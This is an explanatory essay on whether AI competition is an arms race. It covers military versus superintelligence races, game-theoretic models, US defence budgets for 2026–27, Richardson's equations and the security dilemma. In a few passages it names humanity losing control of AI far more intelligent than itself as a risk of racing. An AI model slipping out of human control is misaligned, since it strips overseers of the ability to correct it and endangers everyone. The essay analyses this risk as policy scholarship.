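# Is AI development an arms race? Military competition and the race to superintelligence

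## What the two AI races are and how to tell them apart

An arms race is a rivalry in which two or more states increase their military spending or forces abnormally fast, each because of the other. For more than a decade, people have used the phrase to describe two different contests over artificial intelligence (AI). In a military race, states compete for military advantage from AI, such as better drones or faster targeting, with no fixed finish line. In a singularitarian race, states or companies compete to be first to build transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the economy and power would be comparable to or greater than those of the industrial revolution. They compete because they believe its first owner will gain a decisive and lasting advantage over everyone else.

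"Singularitarian" comes from "technological singularity", the point at which AI begins to design better AI, leading to runaway progress. The label is descriptive, and many people who hold the view do not use it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, writes of a decisive advantage from "superintelligence" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of "powerful AI" and "robust military superiority".

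It matters which contest is under way, if either, because the word "race" can be used to excuse a great deal. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both statements and argues that acting on them could provoke a race that everyone loses. AI Impacts, a research group, separates two claims that get conflated in talk of a race: that people are racing, and that their incentives have the form of a race. Only the claim about incentives can justify moving fast when doing so seriously harms others, or giving up on persuading rivals to slow down.

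Some people find the confusion convenient. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander complains that they treat AI as just another technology when someone raises its dangers, but as a prize too important to delay when someone mentions China.

### Where the two ideas come from

The idea of a military AI race reached a wide public on 28 July 2015, when AI researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an international conference. The letter covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts people matching preset criteria, but not cruise missiles or drones whose pilots choose the targets. The signatories wrote that if any major power pushed ahead with such weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". Because the weapons need no scarce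 raw materials, they expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", mass-produced by every significant military and soon sold to warlords and terrorists on the black market. This race would leave every side armed and have no winner. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. A copy from the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers.

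Carl Shulman had set out the other idea some years earlier, in an essay with Stuart Armstrong on arms races and intelligence explosions. Shulman and Armstrong dismiss the direct use of AI in warfare in a few lines. They argue that drones do not greatly change the balance between leading militaries, because a state that lags slightly can deter or defend with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They are more concerned about an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI improves AI. A state might launch a large project to gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, then use that AI to speed up all further research. Rivals only months behind would then have weapons many technological generations older.

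If, hypothetically, AI made weapons research twenty times faster, a six-month lead would be worth ten years of ordinary progress. Shulman and Armstrong think a gap of many generations is much more likely than any single generation to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. Leads long enough to produce such a gap at that pace have occurred before. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, with gaps of three to eight years between one country and the next, and espionage had sped up the Soviet bomb.

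The essay also contains the safety argument that later writers took up. An accident with advanced AI would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to one party, so each competitor has a reason to give up some caution for speed. Armstrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shulman later built a formal model of this tradeoff.

Both lines of thought produced the phrase "AI arms race." The Alignment Forum wiki entry *AI arms race*, by steven0461 and Ruby, defines such a race as several parties trying to be first to develop machine intelligence, whether or not weapons are involved.

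### What the racers are supposed to be racing for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Some definitions are more demanding. Rendall and colleagues compare AGI with the most competent humans on most tasks, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires that standard in every cognitive domain. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets contributors choose their own definitions of AGI and "race". The choice of definition affects the argument. A few people think AGI has already arrived, and if they are right, reaching it first did not give anyone dominion over others.

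Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in practically every cognitive field. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) analyse a race to superintelligence rather than to AGI because it is the clearest case of a race that would give the winner a decisive advantage. They point out that a state might gain its advantage from AGI by spreading the technology through its economy, whoever built it first.

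Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing typically avoid the term, which makes it hard to tell how large an advantage they have in mind. Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI capability must jump suddenly, because rivals could match gradual progress with their own projects or interfere once they see where it leads. The new AI must also undo nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could do this, because a defender can respond with decoys, randomised movements and other means of delivery.

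*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that scholars tend to deny that AI competition as a whole is an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Such a technology, like electricity, keeps improving, is used across the economy and needs complementary inventions to take full effect. The scholars also accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military applications, so whether there is one remains a separate question.

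### How the two races differ

| | Military race | Singularitarian race |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Stronger forces than the rival's, for as long as the lead lasts | A decisive and lasting lead over everyone |
| Finish line | None | The first AI able to deliver that lead |
| Racers | States | States or companies |
| Main danger | War through miscalculation; the spread of cheap autonomous weapons | Loss of control over the AI itself |
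| Second place | Worth having, since a slightly weaker force can still deter | Worth little, if the winner acts before others catch up |

Most of the table depends on whether the competition has a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word "race" only for competition towards a clearly defined goal. By that definition there is no GDP race, because no level of output ends the competition. The only such goal they can identify for AI is a decisive strategic advantage. If AI does not give the winner that advantage, losing is also much less bad, because the other nations can eventually catch up and the winner cannot dominate them, at least if they act together.

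Alexander illustrates the same point with two weapons. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly less stealthy planes, but when it built the atomic bomb, they had nothing comparable, because there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. He expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber, unless a system crosses some threshold and then improves itself without limit. However, the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and did not become permanent rule. A singularitarian race therefore requires both an all-or-nothing technology and a leader able and willing to use its lead before rivals catch up.

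Knowing who is competing is a weak guide to which race they are in. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. This divides the races by competitor but doesn't specify what each side is trying to win. The United States and China could be in a military race, a singularitarian race, both or neither, and Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have counted five races between these two countries alone. Two companies fighting over chatbot customers are in ordinary commercial competition, even if their executives often talk of winning.

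The dangers of the two races overlap. Rendall and colleagues list three: a rival may overtake, the competition may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of AI far more intelligent than itself. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks. Loss of control is new, and it is why a singularitarian race could go badly even for its winner. Belief in a decisive prize also raises the risk of war, because a state that expects permanent subjection if it loses has more reason to attack its rival's project than one that expects only to have somewhat worse drones.

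One contest can also turn into the other. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, expect an arms race between nation states to evolve into a race to create AI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, argues by contrast that military leaders should stop treating competition for AGI as an extension of existing arms races. These positions are compatible, because armed forces could start with ordinary military aims and change them once officials came to believe in a decisive prize. So a classification may become outdated within a few years.

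### Nash equilibrium, prisoner's dilemma and trust dilemma

Whether rivals must race for a prize depends on what each side gains from every combination of choices, not just on how large the prize is. Game theorists write these gains as a table of payoffs. In the tables below, the row player's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Consider two ships that meet head-on in a channel:

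| | Ship B turns right | Ship B turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Ship A turns right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ship A turns left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both captains turn to their own right, they pass safely, and a captain who switched alone would cause a collision. Both turning right is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both turning left. A game can have several equilibria, and the players won't necessarily end up in a good one.

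In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to represent the case for racing to AGI, a case they reject:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Only the order of the numbers matters.

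The trust dilemma, or stag hunt, looks similar and works differently. Restraint is each player's best choice if it expects restraint from the other. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence has this form, with payoffs such as these:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If B races, A still does better by racing, which yields 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and fear of the other side can lead both states to race even though both would be better off holding back.

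The two games have the same order of payoffs except for whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman say it isn't, because a state that raced alone would still risk war, loss of control of its AI and the collapse of its domestic checks on power.

The difference determines how much an agreement can achieve. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. With the trust dilemma's numbers, restraint is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should hold back whenever *p* exceeds one in nine. Inspections that were fairly likely to detect cheating might give A that much confidence. With the prisoner's dilemma's numbers, A would race at any value of *p*, even if it were certain that B would hold back, and only penalties or rewards that changed the payoffs would stop it.

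### The checks, in order

An analyst who has to classify a particular case can work through five checks.

1. Look at spending. An arms race requires military outlays or forces that grow abnormally fast, each side's because of the other's; the defence analyst Paul Scharre has applied this test to military AI. Commercial investment in data centres does not meet it, however large.

2. Identify the type of technology. A specific weapon gives its owner an advantage on delivery, while a general-purpose technology does so through diffusion, its spread into use across an economy or an armed force.

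3. Estimate the size of the prize. The relevant quantity is the winner's advantage: how much better off the winner is than a loser who survives. It depends on how long the lead lasts and on what a rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten.

4. Work out the structure of the game by ranking the four outcomes for each rival separately. The two rankings need not match, since one state may fear loss of control more than another does.

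5. Examine the conduct of the rivals. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", in the words of an argument that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Useful evidence includes what governments fund, whether researchers still move between countries and whether developers still release their models openly. Conduct cannot stand in for the ranking of outcomes, because rivals may race out of a mistaken belief about each other when both would be better off holding back.

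## Testing whether military AI competition is an arms race

The spending check comes from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace, "Arms Races and Escalation". Wallace required abnormal growth in military spending on both sides, caused by the rivalry itself. He also required that the states have roughly comparable capabilities and that their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.

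He put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, the historical average. In an arms race the rate exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent. A budget doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5 percent annual growth and in about seven at 10 percent. By this standard, a state that buys new technology with a particular rival in mind is not in an arms race as long as its spending grows at the normal pace. Growth between 5 and 10 percent is hard to classify.

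### Scharre's verdict in 2021

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this definition to military AI and concluded that there was no arms race. He accepted that the United States and China arguably meet two of the criteria, since they are roughly comparable powers and each plans its defence around the other. But he found that the competition did not meet the spending criterion. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget of more than $700 billion.

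AI can cause an arms race in Wallace's sense only if it pushes up total military spending, and its share of the budget doesn't show how much it adds to spending growth. Doubling the $5 billion spent on AI would have added 0.7 percentage points to one year's growth. For AI alone to lift growth from 4 percent to 10 percent, spending on it would have had to rise by $42 billion in a single year, which is 6 percent of the $700 billion budget. Scharre left out private investment because most of it did not go into weapons.

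Scharre also cites a more basic objection from Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre agrees because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, called AI "the ultimate enabler" and listed three military uses: steering machines such as drones without human supervision, interpreting information, and helping commanders plan and direct operations.

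How much a state can gain by outspending its rivals depends partly on how quickly military AI spreads. If military AI grows out of commercial AI, Horowitz expects it to spread quickly, which would make it hard for the first country to keep its lead. If the important applications come from secret military research, or need computing power that few can afford, early adopters would gain more. The gain also depends on how armed forces organise themselves to use the technology. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, and the Japanese and American navies overtook it by using carriers as mobile airfields.

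This still leaves room for an arms race in military applications, as the scholars in Hatz's review accept. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War while steel and steam engines were spreading through both their economies. Only military budgets can show whether armed forces are buying AI abnormally fast.

### The budgets for fiscal 2026 and 2027

American military budgets have grown substantially since Scharre wrote. The Department of War's (formerly the Department of Defense's) *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives a total of $861.9 billion for fiscal 2025, $1,009.1 billion for fiscal 2026 and a request of $1,450 billion for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The increases, 17 percent and 44 percent before adjusting for inflation, are both well above Wallace's threshold.

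Most of the 17 percent rise came from a one-off law of July 2025. The regular budget that Congress votes each year rose by only 1 percent, from $848.3 billion to $857.6 billion. The department counts $151.5 billion of the law's money in fiscal 2026, but CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that the department can commit the money at any time from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2029. Spread evenly over those five years, the law's money comes to about $31 billion a year, and the total budget hardly changes between 2025 and 2026. Wallace's definition concerns outlays, meaning money actually spent, so the even spread is probably closer to what he meant.

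The 44 percent is a request, and Congress is unlikely to grant it. It includes $350 billion that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. CSIS found only $60 billion of such money for defence in the budget resolution the House had passed, and the same amount in the Senate's version. The fiscal year then opened under a stopgap law that freezes spending levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). On 12 November the full request still looked like a long shot, according to *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026). Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* describes the reconciliation plan as apparently at a dead end.

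Whether American spending passes Wallace's threshold in 2027 depends on what Congress does:

| What Congress enacts for fiscal 2027 | Total | Change from fiscal 2026, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget as requested, nothing extra | $1,100 billion | +9% |
| Regular budget plus $60 billion | $1,160 billion | +15% |
| Full request | $1,450 billion | +44% |

With inflation of 3 percent, the smallest of these increases would be about 6 percent in real terms, slightly more than a normal year.

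AI's share of the request is much larger than it was in 2020. The department asks for $58.5 billion for AI and for the network meant to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. That is 4.0 percent of the total, nearly six times the share Scharre reported. Most of it, $46.0 billion, would pay for what the department calls an AI Arsenal, which consists of government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centres, plus commercial capacity for surges in demand. The same budget line received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, so all $46.0 billion would be new money. That alone would add 4.6 percentage points to the growth of the military budget, about as much as the whole budget grows in one of Wallace's normal years.

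But this is also the part of the AI request that Congress is least likely to fund. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the whole $46.0 billion in the reconciliation package. Without that money, the AI request falls to $12.5 billion, at most 1.1 percent of the regular budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget, for priorities that include missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions.

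Wallace also requires that the rivalry cause the growth, and there is some evidence that it does. Deterring China is one of four aims in the department's strategy, and the department wants to spend $48.8 billion on critical minerals, largely to end its dependence on rival suppliers. But other items have little to do with China. The reconciliation package contains $36.0 billion for housing, facilities and school vouchers, and the administration presents its spending on defence factories partly as a way to revive American industry. In June the White House asked for a further $67.1 billion for the department, mostly because of the war with Iran.

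China's announced defence budget has grown by about 7 percent a year in recent years, without adjusting for inflation. This is faster than Wallace's normal rate but slower than the rate for an arms race. The announced budget leaves out some military spending, and China publishes no total for military AI, so nobody can repeat Scharre's calculation for China.

Scharre's conclusion that military AI competition is not an arms race therefore still holds, though the case for it is weaker. Only the United States has proposed abnormal growth in spending, Congress has not approved it, and the rivalry with China explains only part of it. If Congress funded the AI Arsenal and Chinese spending then began to grow by more than 10 percent a year, the conclusion would have to change.

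### Why AI spending is hard to count

AI is harder to count than ships or ballistic missiles because it is usually a component of something else. Horowitz points out that the algorithms that tag holiday photos do essentially the same job in Project Maven, a US military programme that analyses drone video. When an air force buys an aircraft that contains such software, its accounts normally record the purchase as an aircraft.

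Totals also depend heavily on what the analyst counts. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026), a set of briefing slides, lists more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, which ExecutiveGov describes as three times the fiscal 2026 level. Adding this to the $58.5 billion gives about $133 billion, or 9 percent of the request. But the largest drone programme includes $13.5 billion for a logistics network of leased sites and container platforms, and only $4.5 billion for the software and testing that let autonomous systems work together.

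Whether American military AI spending has risen sharply or fallen over time also depends on the definition. An increase from $5 billion in fiscal 2020 to $58.5 billion in fiscal 2027 would be nearly twelvefold, or 42 percent a year, far above any threshold for an arms race. But the earlier figure covers only research and development, while the later one is mostly for data centres. The 2027 request includes $2.2 billion for leading-edge AI research and development, less than half the 2020 estimate, although that category is probably narrower than what Bloomberg Government counted.

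Secrecy and accounting add to the uncertainty. The department requests $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" but classifies the details. It describes the AI Arsenal as a multi-year investment but requests all the money in one year, and the procurement volume of the budget shows only $4.2 billion of it. The department also gives its staff access to commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil. The companies that built those models paid most of their development costs, so a military can gain a great deal of capability that its budget barely reflects.

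### Richardson's equations

Wallace's thresholds measure how fast spending grows, but they do not explain why some rivalries settle down and others escalate. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, modelled this with a pair of equations. Let *x* and *y* be the yearly military spending of two similar rivals:

*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = kx − ay + g*

The left side is the rate at which each state's spending changes. *k* measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's spending. *a* measures fatigue, or how much the burden of existing spending holds back further increases. The constant *g* stands for everything that pushes spending up regardless of what the rival spends. Richardson had grievances and ambitions in mind, but *g* can also include domestic pressures.

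Spending levels off when neither side's total is changing. Since the two rivals are identical, *x* equals *y*, and the equation becomes *kx − ax + g* = 0, which gives *x = g/(a − k)*. With *a* = 1 and *g* = 10, each side spends 10 if neither reacts to the other (*k* = 0), 20 if *k* = 0.5, and 100 if *k* = 0.9, of which 90 is a reaction to the rival. If *k* = 1.1, the formula gives −100, an impossible budget. Each side's reaction is then stronger than its fatigue, so both totals rise without limit.

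Suppose the rivals are at rest at 20, and a crisis then makes both more reactive. The table shows what each spends afterwards, taking one unit of time as a year:

| Year | *k* rises to 0.9 | *k* rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 28 | 33 |
| 5 | 51 | 98 |
| 10 | 71 | 226 |
| 20 | 89 | 787 |

In the first year spending grows by 38 percent in one case and by 63 percent in the other, so both look like arms races. Spending by the rivals with *k* = 0.9 keeps growing faster than 10 percent a year for almost five years before it slows and approaches 100. A few years of abnormal growth therefore cannot show whether a rivalry is out of control or its spending is moving to a higher but stable level.

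The two sides need not be equally reactive. If *a* = 1 for both, spending stays bounded as long as the product of their reaction strengths is less than 1. For example, if a nervous state with a *k* of 1.5 faces a calm one with a *k* of 0.5, the nervous state's spending settles at 100 and the calm state's at 60. One side's calm can be enough to prevent a runaway race, although both spend much more than the 10 that each would spend alone.

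Wallace requires that the rivalry cause the growth, so the test is how much of the growth comes from *k* and how much from *g*. The war with Iran and the revival of American industry belong mostly in *g*. Such pressures still affect the rival, so China might respond to American spending that had nothing to do with China. With *k* = 0.5, raising *g* from 10 to 15 for one state alone raises its own spending from 20 to 26.7 and the other's from 20 to 23.3.

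No one can yet estimate *k* for military AI. That would take years of comparable figures from both countries, but the largest American AI programme has appeared in only one budget request. The equations also treat governments as if they reacted automatically. Richardson said they describe what people would do if they did not stop to think.

### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race". Robert Jervis, another political scientist, explained in 1978 that this dilemma arises because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This can happen at any level of spending, and even when no state wants to attack.

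Charles Glaser asked why a state should worry about making a rival less secure. Doing so may deter the rival from attacking or shift the regional balance of power in the state's favor. It becomes a problem when the rival responds. If the rival builds up enough to restore the old balance, both states have spent money they could have used at home and neither is safer. They may even end up worse off if the new weapons change the nature of war. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and the result was more suffering on both sides without much military advantage for either.

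Glaser concludes that arming is sometimes rational even for a state that knows its rival will respond. A state has good reason to arm if its rival is probably aggressive, if attack is easier than defence, so that falling behind would be dangerous, and if it has the resources to keep up. Restraint or arms control is the better choice if defence is easier than attack and the rival probably wants only security. It also helps if each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without looking threatening.

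AI makes it difficult to distinguish defensive from offensive preparations. The American request includes $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites and other targets against drones, which a rival can recognise as largely defensive. But a rival that sees a military data centre being built learns little about its purpose, because the same computers could plan supply routes, direct missile defence or help prepare an attack. The rival may therefore assume it is meant for an attack.

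### Competition in speed

Scharre sees two dangers in this competition even without an arms race. One is that war may become too fast for people to control. Machines react faster than humans, though he thinks humans and machines together still make the best decisions. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines decide and those machines were faster, even when their decisions were bad. Each state might automate more of its forces to keep up, although all would prefer to keep humans in charge.

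Armed forces already automate some tasks that are too fast for people, such as defending ships, bases and vehicles against incoming missiles. If automation spread to wider operations, fighting could escalate before political leaders could react, and they might find it hard to stop the fighting. Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decision-making, and American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar".

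A milder example comes from financial markets, where programs that buy and sell within milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", or sudden collapses in prices. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on limits themselves. The United States and China did this in 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

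Scharre accepts that this competition resembles an arms race in the biologist's sense, in which predator and prey both become faster and neither gains on the other. Wallace's test could easily miss this kind of race, because removing a human approval step from an existing system may cost almost nothing. Two countries could give up much of their control over their forces while their budgets grew at a normal rate.

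American defence leaders have increasingly presented speed as an advantage. In 2018 Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defense, said that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the US Air Force, wrote that the only thing worse than fearing AI was "fearing not having it". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said in November 2025 that the department was "injecting speed and agility into every facet" to outpace its adversaries. In its 2027 budget the department describes its plans for the AI Arsenal as a way "to win the AI arms race". Scharre had advised governments to avoid such language because it can encourage other states to take shortcuts.

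### Shortened testing

The other danger is that armed forces may introduce AI systems before testing them properly. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. One hazard for such aircraft is vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. The developers had planned 103 tests of this phenomenon but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure, investigators from the Government Accountability Office found. In April 2000 vortex ring state caused an Osprey to crash, killing 19 people.

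The Osprey had no foreign competitor. Its programme manager said that the team had prioritised meeting a funding deadline over doing all the testing it could. The case shows that pressure to finish on time can kill people, but not that rivalry between states produces such pressure. Scharre argues that fear of a rival would add to pressures that already exist.

Armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable weapons and often adopt new technology slowly, but Scharre does not find this very reassuring. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Militaries also tolerate accidents more than most organisations. From 2006 to 2020, accidents outside of war killed more than 5,000 US service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. AI is especially hard to test because machine learning can fail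 in unfamiliar ways. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, concluded in 2019 that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe and effective.

The 2027 budget contains plans that could improve testing and others that could weaken it. The department wants to evaluate its AI tools as they operate and to validate new autonomous systems, partly to deliver them sooner. It also plans to rely more on digital models across its engineering programmes, "greatly reducing the need for lengthy, expensive physical testing". It argues that this will reveal problems earlier. That may be true of problems that engineers understand well enough to simulate, but physical tests also reveal problems they did not expect.

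## Ding and Dafoe: AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon

The second check concerns the type of technology. Scharre is one of many writers who compare AI with electricity, but few have worked out what the comparison implies for military power. *Engines of power*, a 2023 article by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, traces how armed forces adopted electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War and considers what AI will do if it follows a similar path. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University. Dafoe, of the AI company DeepMind, has also co-written a formal model of races for risky technologies.

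Most research on military innovation deals with single inventions such as the aircraft carrier or the nuclear weapon. An analyst can date when such an invention arrived, count the states that own it, and explain why some adopted it late by looking at their budgets or the culture of their navies. Ding and Dafoe think this approach misleads when a technology has many uses, each with its own obstacles. They consider even some very important technologies narrow. Aircraft engines keep improving and work well with other inventions, but they have few uses. Nuclear fission changed world politics through only a few military uses.

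Ding and Dafoe use the term "general-purpose military transformation" for the way a general-purpose technology changes fighting power. They expect its effects to be broad, to arrive late, and to come partly through higher industrial productivity. They also expect the transformation to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology.

### How armed forces took up electricity

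In the late nineteenth century many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. In 1896 one publication predicted electric rays of destruction, and a 1911 magazine article described the wars of 1950, in which invisible currents would blow up enemy ammunition stores without warning. Nobody built these weapons. Armed forces instead used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns. The dreadnought, the battleship that Britain and Germany raced to build, also depended on electricity, because electrical communications and range finders allowed a ship to control its heavy guns from one place and hit distant targets.

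The delay was long even for the leaders. Inventors built the electric dynamo, an early generator, in 1866, but American factories did not switch to electric power on a large scale until the 1920s. Radio spread at very different speeds in different services:

| | Navies | Air forces |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich Hertz demonstrates radio waves | 1888 | 1888 |
| First equipment | 1900 (Britain) | 1916–1918 |
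| First use in war | 1904–1905 | First World War, with poor results |
| Widespread use | 1914 (Britain, still patchy) | 1938 (Germany) |
| Years from demonstration to widespread use | 26 | 50 |

Aeroplanes did not exist in 1888, so the second column somewhat overstates the delay. Part of the delay also came from resistance within the military rather than from engineering. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

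The evidence on productivity is weaker. Electric motors on individual machines helped factories standardise their work and expand, and mass production later did much to decide the Second World War. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. But the United States also had a large population, plenty of oil and factories that enemy bombers could not reach, so it is hard to say how much of this output was due to electricity.

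Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry matters. The Russian military trained scientists, subsidised electrical firms and excelled in a few applications. Japan sent a delegation in 1877 to learn about its electric mines, and in 1904 the Russians jammed Japanese radio. But Russia had no leading electrical company, and when the First World War cut off its imports of transformers and measuring instruments, its own industry could not replace them. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At Tannenberg, early in the war, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

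Armed forces in richer countries depended on civilian industry too. Before the war, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army had preferred direct current for its coastal forts but eventually switched to alternating current because civilian utilities had.

Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia fell behind because it was poor or its officers were conservative, rather than because its electrical industry was weak. Submarines arrived in the same period but had few civilian uses. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. Russia nearly kept pace. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships, and Russian boats of one class sank eight in 1916 and 1917. Russian officers were therefore probably able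 to use new technology. The comparison is weaker evidence against poverty as the explanation, because even a poor country can train the small group of specialists that submarines need.

### What this implies for AI

Ding and Dafoe think policymakers and scholars pay too much attention to autonomous weapons. They expect AI to have larger effects in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, and in the factories that supply armed forces.

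They also expect these effects later than most analysts do. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, had its breakthroughs in the early 2010s. If AI followed the same timetable as electricity, the effects might not appear until around the 2050s, whereas the articles they cite put them ten to twenty years away.

Their third conclusion conflicts with Horowitz's expectation that military AI would spread quickly if it grew out of commercial AI. Ding and Dafoe answer that an army did not adopt electricity just by buying one dynamo. To use AI well, armed forces need many engineers who can adapt general models to particular tasks more than they need a few star researchers. If the strongest forces also have the best links to civilian AI, the technology could reinforce their lead. The two positions are partly compatible, since a rival may copy a model within months but still take years to use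 it as well as the leader.

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that all of this rests on one historical case. They also point out that some AI systems can act on their own, which no earlier general-purpose technology could do.

### The logic of strategic assets

A technology that takes decades to spread can still deserve a government's attention now. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give a formula for deciding which ones do:

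*strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization*

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect on the country that the firm or military service making the decision does not take into account. Nationalization is how much more this effect helps or harms one nation than its rivals; the term does not refer to state ownership here.

Because the factors multiply, an asset needs all three to be strategic. Machine guns are important, but most states can easily make or buy them, so they score near zero on externality. Published research in basic science benefits people well beyond the laboratory that funded it, but rivals can read it too, so it scores low on nationalization. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, an asset that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets about 0.08, while one that scores 0.5 on all three gets 0.125. Ding and Dafoe offer no way to measure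 the factors precisely, so analysts can use the formula only to organize their judgements.

They distinguish three kinds of externality:

- Cumulative: an early lead makes it easier to stay ahead. China's aircraft engine makers still lagged behind the top producers despite government support, because development is expensive and experience counts for a great deal.
- Infrastructure: the asset brings gains across the economy or the armed forces that no single firm or service can capture. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but shared nothing with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bomber raid, and no fighters went up to meet it.
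- Dependency: the asset is essential, has few substitutes and comes from few suppliers. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and in the First World War the British blockade cut off the supply.

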